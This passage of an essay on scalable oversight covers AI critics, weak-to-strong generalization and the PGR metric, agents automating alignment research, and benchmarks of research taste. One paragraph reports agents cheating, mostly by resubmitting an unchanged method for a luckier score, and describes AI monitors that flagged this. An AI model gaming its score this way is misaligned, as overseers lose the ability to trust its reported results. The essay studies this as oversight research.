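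Silver and Sutton think it is fairly straightforward to keep such agents in line with people's wishes. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* strongly disagrees, and argues that nobody yet knows how to make powerful agents of this kind follow human commands or care about human welfare. Letting a person choose the goal doesn't help if training doesn't reliably give the agent that goal.

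The ceiling is real where consequences appear quickly and are easy to measure and undo, as with proofs, programs and cakes. It is a less convincing reason to drop prejudgement for a drug dose or a change to a power grid, where people judge a plan in advance to stop a bad one before anyone tries it.

### Helping people judge harder work

A model can help people judge harder outputs by pointing out faults for them to check. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries by imitating criticisms people had written. The summaries answered questions about short passages, and people had deliberately made some of the summaries misleading. Evaluators who saw the model's criticisms found about 50 percent more flaws than those who worked alone. Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms, but even these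 seemed to leave out faults the models could detect.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), also at OpenAI, applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors inserted bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had just found it. The researchers used these examples of known errors to train a critic with RLHF. On programs with naturally occurring bugs, evaluators preferred the critic's comments to those of human reviewers 63 percent of the time. The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many real bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer false ones.

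The method works because checking a criticism is usually easier than finding the fault. A reviewer who would never have noticed an error on line 40 may need only a minute to confirm it. That advantage shrinks if the criticism is hard to follow. A person who sees only the faults a model reports also can't easily tell what it left out.

A second approach accepts that people will give a strong model flawed labels and asks how much it can learn from them anyway. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, with a weak model in the role of the human rater. They trained the weak model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. Their measure was the performance gap recovered:

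PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it learns from correct labels. If the weak supervisor scores 60 percent, the ceiling is 80 percent and the student reaches 75 percent, the PGR is 0.75. A student that copied its supervisor would have a PGR of 0.

When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on standard language tasks, the student typically recovered about half of the gap. A change to the loss raised this to nearly 80 percent:

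(1 − α) · loss on the weak label + α · loss on the student's own confident answer

The second term lets the student keep a high-confidence answer that differs from the supervisor's label. This makes sense if the strong model already has the relevant knowledge and the labels mainly indicate which task to do.

The results were far worse on the task closest to RLHF. When the student had to learn which ChatGPT replies people preferred, it usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap. One possible reason is that a strong model can already tell whether one sentence follows from another better than it can predict which reply a particular group of raters would choose, so weak labels can elicit less from it.

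AI agents have since made large gains on this problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had agents propose training methods, run the experiments and build on the results. According to Anthropic, nine agents working in parallel reached a PGR of 0.97 on a chat dataset after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, and beat a human-tuned baseline. The models and data differ from those of Burns and colleagues, so 0.97 isn't directly comparable with their 10 percent. After each experiment, the agents also received a score based on the correct labels needed to calculate a PGR. A developer won't have this advantage when human labels are the best available.

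### Agents against a fixed measure

The same kind of agent also did well on faults that people have long used human feedback to correct. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten such faults, including sycophancy, deception, hallucination and social bias. For each, they selected three to five benchmarks and had five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, work on a small open model for up to 48 hours. The agents read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or use the benchmarks' data.

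A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores, so they couldn't ignore a hard benchmark. A method that closed 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third would have an ordinary average of 53 percent but a geometric mean of zero. Methods were disqualified if they significantly reduced the model's general ability in mathematics, knowledge or following instructions.

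The best methods reduced all ten faults, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark that the agents never saw and to models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, while the researchers closed 20 percent.

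Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the human researchers never saw a result and couldn't revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it is partly due to luck. Luck alone probably doesn't explain the gap on deception, but the agents searched at length while the researchers made a single attempt.

Starting from a researcher's idea made no difference to the agents' results, in 30 runs with one and 30 without. But the agents in both groups had read the same published research, so this doesn't show that they could do without human ideas. When they worked on sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods built on one known approach.

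Another experiment bears more directly on how many human labels a developer needs. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. The trained model scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The best dataset had about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets, whereas Meta used more than 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2's chat version. But the early version had already learned from some alignment-related examples, and the audit covered only the ten faults the agent was working on, so the result is not evidence that 2,400 examples are enough to train a whole assistant.

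The project also used AI critics instead of human reviewers. One model read the code of every proposed method before it ran, another compared the code with the agent's written description, and a third looked for cheating afterwards. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the count excludes any cheating the critics missed, and Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

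People chose the ten faults, the benchmarks and the rules before the agents started work. Chen and colleagues think work will probably be divided this way, with people also refining the methods that agents find. They add that people need to reselect benchmarks as models improve, and that agents have no target when a fault is too new or too rare for anyone to have measured it.

### Judging which research is worth doing

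Models have done much worse when the task was to choose a project. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers score 135 research proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test uses 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. Other researchers' scores favored the same proposal an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researcher's preference 60 percent of the time, and nearly all the other models were within the range that guessing could produce.

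Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general benchmarks for agents, but Baig and colleagues found that both scored near chance on this test. Because the test has only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, which is too wide to rank models with similar scores.

Part of the shortfall comes from a specific bias. Each proposal answered a question, and both the researchers and the models had instructions not to dwell on how well it did so, but the models often judged by that anyway. Fable 5 scored 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Hiding the question improved models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Baig and colleagues expect that future models could catch up with people, and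 a bias this regular looks easier to fix than a general lack of judgement.

The researchers' judgements are also less reliable than the 77 percent figure suggests. Before discussion, and before any pairs were dropped, the researchers agreed with one another 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Their judgements became informative only after they had talked and the pairs they were unsure about were dropped. The test also does not establish which proposals would have led to good research. It uses experts' preferences because no better standard exists, and Baig and colleagues think that measuring models on such work will probably still require human data.

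Other tests from late 2026 show a similar divide. In *TasteVal* (2026), the best model designed experiments for fixed research problems better than the expert baseline. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models produced better study designs than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions. In *rTaste* (2026), about three in five of the small experiments that four large models proposed were useful, but the models were less good at judging their own proposals than at making them.

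Models are thus strongest at improving a measure that somebody has defined, and weaker at deciding what to pursue. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends giving models the "number-go-up tasks" so that researchers have more time to decide which numbers matter. But deciding what is good involves both forecasting and choosing, and models may well get better at forecasting.

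The recorded discussions in *TASTE* give a rough idea of why researchers disagree. In 17 percent of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 23 percent they had different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings. Careful reading or an experiment could settle these disagreements, and a model might eventually do both better than an expert. In another 21 percent, the researchers gave different weight to a project's importance, novelty and chances of success. Better forecasts would not settle which weights to use unless the researchers already agreed on what the research was for.
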